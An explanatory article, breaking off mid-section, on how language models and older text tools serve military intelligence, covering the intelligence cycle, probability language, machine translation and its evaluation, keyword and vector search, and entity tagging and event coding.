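# Language Models in Military Intelligence and Decision Support: Translation, Summarisation, Assessment and Planning

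## How military intelligence works with text

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what commanders need to know about their adversaries and the places where their forces operate. The term also refers to the product of that work. A ratification draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* defines intelligence as the product of "directed collection and processing of information" about the environment and about what the people and organisations in it can do and intend to do. Much of that information is text, such as transcripts of intercepted calls, notes of conversations with informants, newspaper articles and social media posts, often in languages that few of the staff can read. Natural-language processing (NLP) is the handling of human language by computer. Its leading method is now the language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts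 of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, translate, summarise and answer questions.

### From a commander's question to an answer

Intelligence staffs describe their work as a cycle, which *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) divides into direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. NATO counts four phases because it treats analysis as part of processing. In practice, many cycles run at once and at different speeds. NATO allows staffs to pass on urgent material unprocessed as long as they add the right caveats.

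In an invented example, a brigade wants to move armoured vehicles over a river, and its staff asks whether a bridge damaged some weeks ago can carry them. Direction means turning that need into questions that someone can go and answer. NATO doctrine starts from a few "priority intelligence requirements", each tied to a decision the commander must make, and breaks them down twice. Here the priority might be where armour can cross the river. The first breakdown would give questions about the condition of each bridge, and the second would give small factual questions, such as whether a bridge is open, which is the heaviest vehicle to have crossed it, and when.

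Collection then brings in three reports:

- an intercepted telephone call about the bridge, in which the key word can mean either "completed" or "done for" (English "finished" has the same double sense);
- a local news item stating that 12 lorries "reportedly" crossed;
- a social media post that repeats the news item, but gives the number as 20 lorries and spells the name of the town differently.

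In NATO's scheme, processing begins with collation, which means logging reports and grouping related ones. Even at this stage, someone has to notice when two spellings name the same town. In the next step, evaluation, the analyst gives each source a letter from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot be judged), and each piece of information a digit from 1 (completely credible) to 6 (truth cannot be judged). An unknown social media account would get an F, while a probably true report from a usually reliable source would be rated B2. The analyst should choose the letter and the digit independently, since a reliable source can pass on false information.

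The staff then picks out the significant facts, fits them together and judges what they mean. Of the three reports, only the news item supports an open bridge. The post is a copy of it and corroborates nothing, and the intercept supports either answer until somebody settles the meaning of one word. Counting the post as a second source would be a mistake, and NATO warns of a wider form of it, circular reporting, in which units use one another's reports as support before anyone has weighed all the sources together. One claim can then look like several. Even if the lorries did cross, the bridge may not hold a tank. A fully loaded lorry seldom weighs much over 40 tonnes, many Western tanks weigh more than 60, and the news item does not give the lorries' loads.

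Dissemination, the last phase, delivers the answer to the commander as a written report or a briefing. It has to arrive before the brigade moves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (2023) states that 80% of the intelligence on time, with caveats, is better than 100% of it too late.

### The sources and their volume

Intercepted calls are communications intelligence, which NATO's 2016 doctrine defines as intelligence derived from communications by people other than the intended recipients. It gives access to what adversaries tell each other, but usually in fragments and without the context that the speakers share. Human intelligence comes from interviews, informants and similar contacts, and NATO values it for what it can reveal about intentions, morale and relationships. News items and online posts are open-source intelligence,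 which comes from publicly available material, including material that anyone can buy. NATO expected open sources to supply mostly background, with an occasional television report useful for current events. Images, radar signals and sound recordings also feed the intelligence cycle, but they become text only when somebody describes them.

All of this is more than staffs can read. This is not a new problem, and Nitzl and colleagues cite a 1986 work for the point that there is more data to process than anyone can handle in a reasonable time. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the growing volume one of the biggest challenges in producing intelligence, and expects it to keep straining the human capacity for analysis.

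Part of the cause is organisational. NATO doctrine acknowledges that commands often fund collection better than the means of processing and distributing what they collect, and that intelligence staffs will probably never have enough people to meet every request. Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026) makes a similar case about the United States, where drones and open sources add to the volume of information while the workforce remains limited and relies increasingly on contractors. Collecting more can then make decisions worse if nobody reads the report that matters.

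### What an assessment must contain

Processing text faster is useful only if the finished assessment still meets the required standards. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the US standards to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, after which Congress required such standards in a 2004 law. Research from the National Intelligence University lists that estimate among those that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

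The current standards are set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft standards". The first is to describe the quality and credibility of the sources, including their age, access, possible bias and possible deception. The second is to express and explain uncertainty. The third is to distinguish the underlying information from the analysts' assumptions and judgments. In the bridge example, the information is that a news site reported 12 lorries. It would be an assumption that the lorries were loaded, and a judgment that the bridge can bear 40 tonnes. The sentence "the bridge is carrying heavy traffic" mixes all three.

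The fourth standard requires analysts to consider alternative explanations, for example that the word on the telephone meant "done for" and the lorries used another crossing. The other five require relevance to the customer, clear argument, an explanation of how the judgment differs from earlier ones, accuracy, and visual material where it helps. As part of the accuracy standard, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong.

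Intelligence writing is most exact about uncertainty. In CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who shaped American intelligence analysis in its early decades, described the task as first deciding how likely an attack is, then drafting language that conveys "our exact judgment". ICD 203 fixes the language in advance by giving analysts two sets of terms to choose from. If they mix the sets, they must add a note that the terms mean the same.

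| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

NATO's scale has five steps: highly unlikely (below 10%), unlikely (10–40%), even chance (40–60%), likely (60–90%) and highly likely (above 90%). The same words cover different ranges on the American scale, where 85% is "very likely" rather than "likely", and 57% is "likely" rather than an "even chance". Copying a term from an American report into an allied one, by hand or by machine, may therefore change the probability being reported.

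Confidence is separate from likelihood. Nitzl and colleagues describe the NATO scheme as two questions: how likely is the event, and how sure is the analyst of that judgment, given the quality of the information? NATO rates confidence as high (good information from several kinds of collection), moderate (credible, but uncorroborated or open to several readings) or low (fragmentary, or from dubious sources). An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The bridge may also have an even chance of being open, but with low confidence, and a single good photograph could overturn the estimate. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The brigade's staff might write: "The bridge is likely to be open to lorries. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one second-hand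 news item."

### Intelligence and decision support

From that answer, the commander learns what is probably happening and how sure the staff is, but not what the brigade could do about it. It could cross here, take a longer route, or bring up its own bridging equipment. Each of these is a course of action, a possible plan for reaching the objective, and decision support means helping a commander find and compare such plans. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person decides. McMahon quotes Mark Lowenthal, formerly a senior CIA official for analysis, for the traditional view that analysts should reduce policymakers' uncertainties, "not make their decisions for them". British doctrine keeps intelligence and planning procedurally separate, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Doctrine bite size JDP 2-00* describes intelligence as feeding a seven-stage planning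 process.

Intelligence work partly overlaps with planning and advice on what to do. Intelligence staffs work out the adversary's possible courses of action, and under British doctrine they identify the most likely and the most dangerous. ODNI bans analysts from advocating a policy but wants them to address factors that affect opportunities for action. Nitzl and colleagues go further and give a recommended course of action as an example of what an intelligence product may contain. With a language model, a user can move from assessment to recommendation by typing one more question. The same program that answers "Is the bridge open?" will also answer "Should we cross there?", and a mistake in the first answer carries over into the second.

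### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the program takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The numbers come to encode grammar, vocabulary in many languages and a great deal of information about the world, because all of these help prediction.

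To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a made-up example, it gives "open" a probability of 40% and "closed" 25% after "The bridge is now". Most systems pick somewhat at random from the likely tokens, so the same request can produce different answers.

The prompt is the text a user gives the model, usually an instruction and some material to work on. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both the prompt and the answer, that the model can take into account at once. In leading models it now holds hundreds of thousands of words, enough for three reports about a bridge but far too little for a headquarters' archive. Many systems therefore search the archive first and put only the relevant documents into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This morning's intercept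 cannot have been in the training text, so it can affect the answer only if it is in the prompt.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions, and an army could use it to teach a model the army's report format. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, whereas a prompt affects only the current conversation.

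This procedure does not check whether a sentence about the bridge is true. Training favours text that resembles what people write, and people write about reopened bridges in confident, specific sentences. The likeliest next words therefore read as fact even when the model has little information. Given the three reports and a request for a summary, it might write that engineers have strengthened the deck and that 32 lorries have crossed. No report mentions engineers, and the figure of 32 comes from counting one convoy twice. A fluent statement that is false, or that the model's sources do not support, is called a hallucination. Even if engineers had strengthened the deck, the sentence would breach ODNI's third standard, because a reader could not tell it from reported information.

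Nitzl and colleagues' test system answers questions with references to the full source texts. They found that these references reduce the problem but do not remove it. When they tried different settings for automatic summaries, they also found that the summaries included too much knowledge from the model's training.

Older language software fails in narrower ways. A text-analysis service is a ready-made program for one task, such as detecting a document's language or tagging the names in it, and customers usually rent it from a cloud company. Some of these services run on neural networks closely related to language models, but their output is more limited. A name tagger attaches labels from a short list to words already on the page, so it may label the town as a person or miss it, but it cannot add a convoy that the text doesn't mention. Customers can measure its error rate against a sample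 that people have labelled by hand. A language model can replace many such services, but it is much harder to test because its answer can be any text. With the intercepted call, a tagger would mark the place names, and a linguist would still have to interpret the ambiguous word. A language model asked for an English version will normally choose one of the two meanings, and unless the prompt asks for alternatives, the analyst may not learn that the word had another meaning.

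## Translating foreign-language material

The brigade's staff reads only English, so it relies on a translation of the intercepted call about the bridge. American defence and intelligence agencies have funded machine translation research since the 1950s, and the weaknesses of each method led researchers to try the next.

### From dictionary rules to neural networks

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. An operator punched the Russian onto cards in Latin letters. The program looked up each word in a dictionary of 250 entries and used six rules to choose between meanings and put the words in order. The English read well, partly because the team had picked sentences that suited the program. The team's leaders predicted practical translation within three to five years, and the Department of Defense,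 the CIA and the National Science Foundation then provided funding.

The method failed with a realistic vocabulary because common words have many meanings, and nobody could write enough rules to choose between them. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which those three funders had asked for, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. Most American funding stopped. The Air Force still began running SYSTRAN, a rule-based system, in 1970, mainly so that its specialists could skim Soviet technical papers.

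In the late 1980s, IBM researchers replaced handwritten rules with counts from existing translations, starting with the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. For a foreign sentence f, a statistical system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is how probable e is as English, which the system estimates from English text alone. The second is how probable f would be as a translation of e, which it estimates from pairs of matching sentences. Later versions worked with short phrases instead of single words. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded such systems on a large scale in its GALE programme from 2005. The systems took in Arabic and Chinese news, broadcasts and web pages, and produced English text and answers to analysts' questions. The English was often clumsy, because a system that joins short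 phrases cannot keep distant parts of a sentence consistent. The systems also needed millions of sentence pairs, which existed for Arabic and Chinese but not for Somali or Pashto.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the MATERIAL programme for such languages in 2017. A user typed a query in English, and the system searched foreign texts and recordings and returned the ones that seemed relevant, each with a short English summary. The system could tolerate poor translations because the summary only had to let an English speaker decide what to send to a linguist.

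By then neural translation was replacing statistical translation. Developers still train neural systems on sentence pairs, but these systems process the entire foreign sentence before producing the first English word, and grammar and word order improved sharply. Google moved its public service to the new method in 2016, and Facebook did so in 2017. Errors became harder to spot because statistical systems usually produced broken English when they went wrong, while neural ones could produce a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning. Most neural systems also translated one sentence at a time and did not accept instructions.

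### How a language model translates

To translate the call, a user puts the transcript into the prompt with an instruction such as "Translate into English". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model adjusts those numbers according to the other tokens in the prompt, so the word for "bridge" gets different numbers in a call about a river than in a call about a dentist. The model then writes the English one token at a time, as it writes any text, using the foreign text and the English so far as input. It has no separate dictionary or grammar. It learned how languages correspond from its training text, most of which is not translation, and developers usually improve its translations by fine-tuning it on translated examples.

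*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model revises its translation several times, keeping every version. Language models then compare the versions in pairs, and the version that wins the most comparisons becomes the output. The team built the system for the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's best-known public tests.

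Language models improve on sentence-by-sentence systems mainly by using context. If the speakers ordered steel beams in an earlier call, a model with that call in its prompt can use it to interpret a later one. Users can also add instructions and a glossary. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) lists the four kinds of instruction on which the 2026 test graded systems: formal or informal voice, glossaries, structured text, and style and expressions. An army could use a glossary to keep the English name of a vehicle consistent across thousands of reports, or to record what a unit's nicknames refer to.

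A model can also comment on the text it translates. *In the Blind* (2026), an account of another entry in that year's test, gives a two-stage prompt. The model first lists idioms, irony and ambiguous words with the intended meaning of each, then translates accordingly. Because the contest compared finished translations, it makes sense that the prompt tells the model to leave this analysis out of the final version, but an intelligence staff would want to keep the list.

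### How to measure a translation

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, compares a system's output with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. It calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With p₁ to p₄ as the four shares over the whole test set, the score is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

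where b is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the bridge was completed on Tuesday morning". The output "the bridge was destroyed on Tuesday morning" shares six of its seven words with the reference and four of its six word pairs. "They finished the bridge on Tuesday morning" shares only five words and three pairs. The translation with the wrong meaning comes out ahead. BLEU also needs a reference, so a staff can use it to test a system in advance but not to check this morning's intercept.

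Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They can give credit for synonyms, and some need no reference translation. *In the Blind* used three learned metrics to choose among many candidate translations and found that the metrics can be badly wrong. For one piece of film dialogue being translated from English into Kazakh, the candidate that scored best on all three was in fluent Russian. A penalty for output in the wrong language caught this error, but nothing similar protected against ordinary bad translations. MetricX rated TranslateGemma, a small specialised model, best of seven model families, but human raters gave the chosen TranslateGemma translations an average of 54 out of 100, against 81 for those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

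Developers can also train a system to score well on automatic metrics. In the 2025 test, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores for every human-rated language pair except one, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that this happened because its developers had used two automatic metrics as its training signal. *North Small Translate* (2026) drops xCOMET and MetricX from its evaluation because they no longer track human judgment well, and uses a language model as the judge instead.

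Such judges are better, though not in every respect. Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems but weaker than older reference-based metrics at judging single passages. A year later they led on both. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reports that language models' agreement with human raters was about 0.83, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for COMET and 0.75 for chrF, which counts matching runs of characters. Language-model judges may still be biased, however. Human raters ranked translations that people wrote from scratch first, but the judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) seems to score machine translations that people have corrected higher, perhaps because they stay closer to the structure of the source.

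All these metrics are meant to imitate human error marking. WMT mostly uses Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Under a stricter scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, raters also classify each error, and the score is calculated from fixed penalties. Raters often disagree. In the 2025 test, the correlation between raters' scores for the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found that raters had missed obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. Raters also did not consider what a commander might do because of a mistake. One wrong verb in a long, otherwise excellent paragraph lowers the score by only a few points, even if it changes whether a bridge is reported as standing.

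### Results by language

Kocmi and colleagues had people score translations in 16 language pairs for the 2025 test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, was in the top group for 14 of them and matched or beat professional translators in 10.

| From English into | Best system | Its score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 88.7 |
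| Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Different people rated each language, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, scored well despite having little training text. Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, scored very badly. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations into Maasai largely unusable and say that systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored just as badly and the raters hardly agreed, so the low score may also reflect poor reference translations or inconsistent rating. The choice of system matters a great deal for smaller languages. In Icelandic, Anthropic's Claude 4 scored 47.8, thirty points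 below Gemini.

The 2026 test was harder, and human translators did better in it. *In the Blind* recalculates the results for 44 systems and 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch came first in these results, although it was available for only six pairs, and the best models were close behind. The team's own entry averaged 81 for Armenian and 78 for Kazakh, but 72 for Russian and 68 for Belarusian. Wherever the team's metrics had picked a candidate translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the entry was within about two points of the six strongest systems.

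Newer models have narrowed the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, at least on clean text. Tencent's team tested translation to and from English on short edited passages, using language models as judges. For 33 widely used languages, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95 and Microsoft Translator, a conventional service, scored 89. For 64 languages with less available text, the scores were 94 and 79. The test passages have been public since 2022, so some of the models may have been trained on them. The judging may also be unreliable. One of the two models behind Tencent's main score, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the systems tested, and it got the highest average. For translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur and three other languages of China, GPT-6.1 Sol's main score was 92, but a second judge gave it 72. Tencent also left the three smallest languages, Ligurian,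 Ladin and Northern Sami, out of its results on the 2026 test.

Everyday material is harder for models to translate than benchmark text. The same team checked its previous model on 5,000 samples from real use and found at least one accuracy error in 56% of the translations and an omission or addition in 21%. Its new model cuts omissions and additions by 74%, which would still leave them in between 5% and 6% of translations.

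### Dialect, slang, speech and special terms

Intercepts and posts contain a lot of unedited language. In the Egyptian Arabic test, GPT-4.1 scored 77, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3, although Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, when the task called for Egyptian. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would translate intercepted Egyptian speech, because analysts need translation out of the dialect, and a model may do that well even if it writes the dialect badly. None of the language pairs with human scores in the 2025 test involved translating into English.

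The tests cover slang through social media text. In 2026, raters gave the *In the Blind* entry 69 for social media posts and 83 for news, and a fifth of its social media passages scored below 50. The conference had warned participants to expect internet slang and drawn-out spellings, such as "tbh" and "yuhuuuuuu", and asked that systems reproduce this style on request (WMT, 2026).

Transcribed speech is harder still. For the 2025 test, the organisers cut clips of 30 to 50 seconds from online videos and ran them through a speech recogniser. Participants received the video and the uncorrected transcript. The best system for Estonian scored 71 on speech and 83 on news, and the best for Russian scored 77 and 84. Kocmi and colleagues attributed the low scores to recognition errors. The *In the Blind* entry averaged 63 on speech in 2026, partly because of the metrics it used to select among candidate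 translations. It scored 80 where the selected translation came from a leading model and 53 where it came from a smaller one. Human translators scored 83 on the speech they translated. An intercepted radio call, with static and two people talking at once, would presumably be harder than an online video.

Neither year's general test had a category for military text. Ordinary words that also have a military sense, such as "battery", "company", "shell" and "magazine" in English, are an obvious source of error. WMT (2025), which covers a separate test on terminology, describes translation in specialised fields such as law, finance and science as "far from being solved", even with general translation near human quality. Code words can hide the meaning even when the translation is correct. If two soldiers have agreed to call tanks "cows", an accurate translation of "three cows went to the river"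 won't show that the message is about tanks. A glossary can supply the meaning, but only after an analyst has worked it out.

### Translation for triage and translation for decisions

Triage means sorting a large volume of material to find the part worth a linguist's time. A translation used for triage has to preserve the topic, the names and the general meaning, while one used to support a decision has to be accurate in the sentence the decision depends on.

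An error rate that is acceptable for triage may be too high when a commander acts on a single message. Suppose a system badly mistranslates one message in twenty, and a headquarters receives 2,000 messages a day, of which 40 matter. If every bad translation hides a message's importance, triage loses about two of the 40, which may be acceptable when linguists could read only 100 of the 2,000 anyway. A commander who acts on a single message has a one in twenty chance of relying on a bad translation, and a higher chance if the message depends on a slang or ambiguous word. In triage, a harmless message that looks alarming goes to a linguist, who corrects the translation, but nobody rereads an important message that looks harmless unless the headquarters has linguists check a random sample of the rejected messages.

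In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in the occupied West Bank after he posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with the Arabic for "good morning". The newspaper Haaretz, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, reported that Facebook's automatic translation gave "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's rendering of the greeting in Latin letters was not an Arabic word, but could look like the verb "to hurt". Gizmodo Australia repeated this explanation and reported that police released the man after several hours. Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that police confirmed arresting him by mistake on suspicion of incitement, but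 neither confirmed nor denied the rest.

The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'* reports that the bulldozer in the photograph added to the officers' concern, since attackers had used bulldozers before. The photograph was harmless in itself but seemed to support the mistranslation. As a triage result, "attack them" was a reasonable cause to call an Arabic speaker, who would have cleared the matter up in seconds, but it was worthless as grounds for an arrest.

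Machine translation has become much better since 2017, but a reader who does not know the language is no better able to notice an error. A linguist should therefore check at least the important sentences in any translation that supports a decision. The original should stay attached, with a note of who or what translated it. This also follows from the US analytic standards, which require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, because machine translation is another step that can introduce errors.

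### The ambiguous word about the bridge

A model that assigns a 60% probability to "completed" and 40% to "done for" as translations of the ambiguous word in the intercepted call will usually write "The bridge has been completed", without showing the staff the percentages.

The effect of the translation error on the assessment can be calculated. Suppose that after reading the news item about the lorries, the staff puts the chance that the bridge is open at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that a clear statement that the bridge had been completed would be six times as probable if it were open as if it were closed. Such a statement would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the judgment from "likely" to "very likely" on the American scale. But the speaker used an ambiguous word. If that word is equally probable whether the bridge is open or closed, the call is no evidence either way and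 the estimate should stay at 60%. The error also wrongly raises the staff's confidence, since the staff now seems to have two independent sources from two kinds of collection.

Context can make the mistake harder to detect. Suppose the staff puts the news item and the intercept into the same prompt. The model may then choose "completed" because the news item says that lorries crossed. This is a sensible guess, and a human linguist might make the same one. But the translated call now agrees with the news item because the news item shaped the translation, so counting it as corroboration is circular reporting. It is safer to translate each report separately first, and to record any outside information later used to settle a meaning.

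The opposite choice can also mislead the staff. If the model writes "The bridge is done for", they may send the brigade on a long detour or reject a correct news item as false.

A prompt can ask for every plausible reading of each ambiguous word, but the model may not notice that a word is ambiguous. Comparing several translations of the same passage is a partial check. Contest systems like that of Wu and colleagues discard the losing versions, but disagreement among the versions may be the most useful output for an analyst. Agreement is weaker evidence because the translations can all repeat the same error. If a model gives "completed" a 95% probability each time, eight separate translations will all contain it about two times in three, even if the speaker meant "done for".

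The word "finished" keeps both meanings in English, so a careful translation could read "The bridge is finished [the original can mean 'completed' or 'done for']." The bracketed note is necessary because many readers would otherwise take "finished" to mean "built." With the note, staff also know to have a linguist listen to the recording, since the transcript does not show whether the speaker sounded pleased or angry.

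## Search, entity tagging and event coding

Once the intercepted call is in English, it goes into an archive with perhaps a million other reports, and the brigade's staff has to find everything else in the archive about the bridge. Armies had software for this long before language models. It searched for words, marked names and sorted reported events into fixed categories. Much of it is still used because it is fast and gives the same results for the same input.

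### Keyword search

A search program builds an index in advance that lists the documents containing each word. A query for "bridge Darvesk" (Darvesk is an invented name for the town) then takes milliseconds, because the program only has to look up two lists. It is harder to decide which of the thousands of matching reports to show first.

In 1972 the British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed giving rare words more weight than common ones. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) combines that idea with a count of how often the word occurs. The weight of one word in one document is

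f × log(N / n)

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the archive and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose 20,000 of a million reports contain "bridge" and 200 contain "Darvesk". With logarithms to base 10, each "bridge" is worth 1.7 points and each "Darvesk" 3.7. A report that names the town once and the bridge twice scores 7.1. A report that mentions bridges four times and never names the town scores 6.8, almost as much, although its bridges could be anywhere.

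BM25, which researchers at City University in London developed in the early 1990s, is now the usual formula. It lowers the value of repetition and corrects for length:

log(N / n) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here L is the document's length, A is the average length in the archive, and k and b are settings, commonly 1.2 and 0.75. The original formula uses a slightly different logarithm, which makes almost no difference for rare words. In a document of average length, four mentions of a word count 1.7 times as much as one, and more mentions can never raise this above 2.2 times. The report that names the town now scores 6.0, and the one about bridges in general scores 2.9.

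Staff can see why a report ranked first, because each matching word contributes a known number of points. But the program cannot find a report that contains none of the search words. A search for "Darvesk" misses the social media post that spells the town "Darwesk", and a search for "bridge" misses a report that "lorries are getting over the river again". The traditional remedy is a list of synonyms and spellings, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

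### Search by meaning

Newer systems compare meanings instead. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its developers have trained it so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program turns the query into a vector too, then returns the passages whose vectors point in most nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

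cos(a, b) = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. Identical directions give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With made-up vectors of only two numbers, "Is the bridge open?" might be (0.8, 0.6), "lorries are getting over the river again" (0.6, 0.8) and "the dentist fitted a bridge" (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the query's similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with the lorries and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with the dentist. A keyword search would have returned the dentist and missed the lorries. If the network has learned from several languages, a sentence and its translation also get similar vectors, and an English query can find an Arabic post that nobody has translated yet.

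Vectors represent details poorly. "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their vectors are often close together. Grid references and vehicle numbers have little meaning for a network to capture. Staff also cannot see why a passage ranked first. Many systems therefore run both keyword and vector search and merge the two rankings. In retrieval-augmented generation, the language model receives only the passages that this search returns.

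### Precision, recall and F1

In 1987 a US Navy laboratory held the first Message Understanding Conference, where research teams ran their programs on the same naval messages. Six more conferences followed up to 1998, with DARPA's support. In 1991 and 1992 the texts were news reports about terrorism in Latin America, and for each attack a program had to fill in a form with the date, place, attackers, victims and weapons. The organisers scored the forms on precision and recall, two measures borrowed from research on document search.

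Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 mentions of bridges. A system returns 80 mentions, of which 60 are correct. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, with 20 false finds and 40 misses. The 1992 conference added a single number for ranking systems, now usually written as F1:

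F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this case, F1 is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. A system cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only precision or only recall. For example, one that marked every word as a bridge would have perfect recall but almost no precision, so its F1 would be close to zero.

Systems with the same F1 can suit different jobs. If a set of reports contains 100 mentions of bridges, a system that returns 80 mentions, 60 of them correct, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. A second system that returns 125 mentions, 75 of them correct, has the same F1, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75. It misses 25 bridges instead of 40, but the staff has to discard 50 false finds instead of 20. A brigade looking for any possible crossing would probably prefer the second system. Where a system sorts texts into several categories, researchers often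 calculate F1 for each category and take the plain average, called macro-F1, which gives a rare kind of event as much weight as a common one.

### Tagging names and linking them to places

The 1995 conference introduced named-entity recognition as a separate task. Programs had to mark people, organisations, places, dates, times and sums of money in newspaper articles. The best reached an F1 of about 0.96, close to human performance, while no system reached 0.60 at filling in forms about whole events. Names are easier to identify because the evidence is usually in the word itself or next to it, whereas the details of one event may be scattered over several paragraphs.

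Early taggers relied on lists of known names and on handwritten patterns, such as "a capitalised word after 'Colonel' is a person". Later, developers trained taggers on texts that people had labelled. For each word, a trained tagger calculates the probability of labels such as "starts a place name", "continues a place name" and "not a name", then picks the most probable sequence of labels. In "Colonel Darvesk reached the river", the word "Colonel" should make "person" a more probable label for "Darvesk" than "place". Modern taggers are neural networks that learn which clues are useful, but they still assign labels from a fixed set. A staff that wants to add "bridge" or "ferry" as a category has to label examples and retrain the tagger.

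A tag shows that "Darwesk" is a place but not which place. Counting the letters that differ between two spellings is not enough to identify the town, because Darvesk is one letter away from Darwesk but also from Darvensk, which might be another town 200 kilometres away. A program therefore looks up the candidates in a gazetteer, a list of places with their coordinates and known spellings, and then compares the context. If the news item and the post mention the same river and only one candidate lies on it, the match is fairly safe.

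A language model can make this comparison if the prompt lists the candidates from the gazetteer and allows the answer "none of these". Without the list, it has to rely on what it learned in training, which mostly covers well-known names. For this reason, *LEMONADE* (2025) requires systems to link the participants in an event to entries in a fixed database. This multilingual test is built on conflict records that about 200 regional experts compiled.

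### Event coding

Event coding turns a report into a record of who did what to whom, where and when. Political scientists did this by hand in the 1970s, and from the early 1990s the Kansas Event Data System did it automatically from news text. The best-known set of categories is CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which dates from 2002. It has 20 main types of action, each divided into narrower codes. The main types include 01 (make a public statement), 07 (provide aid), 13 (threaten), 14 (protest), 19 (fight) and 20 (use unconventional mass violence).

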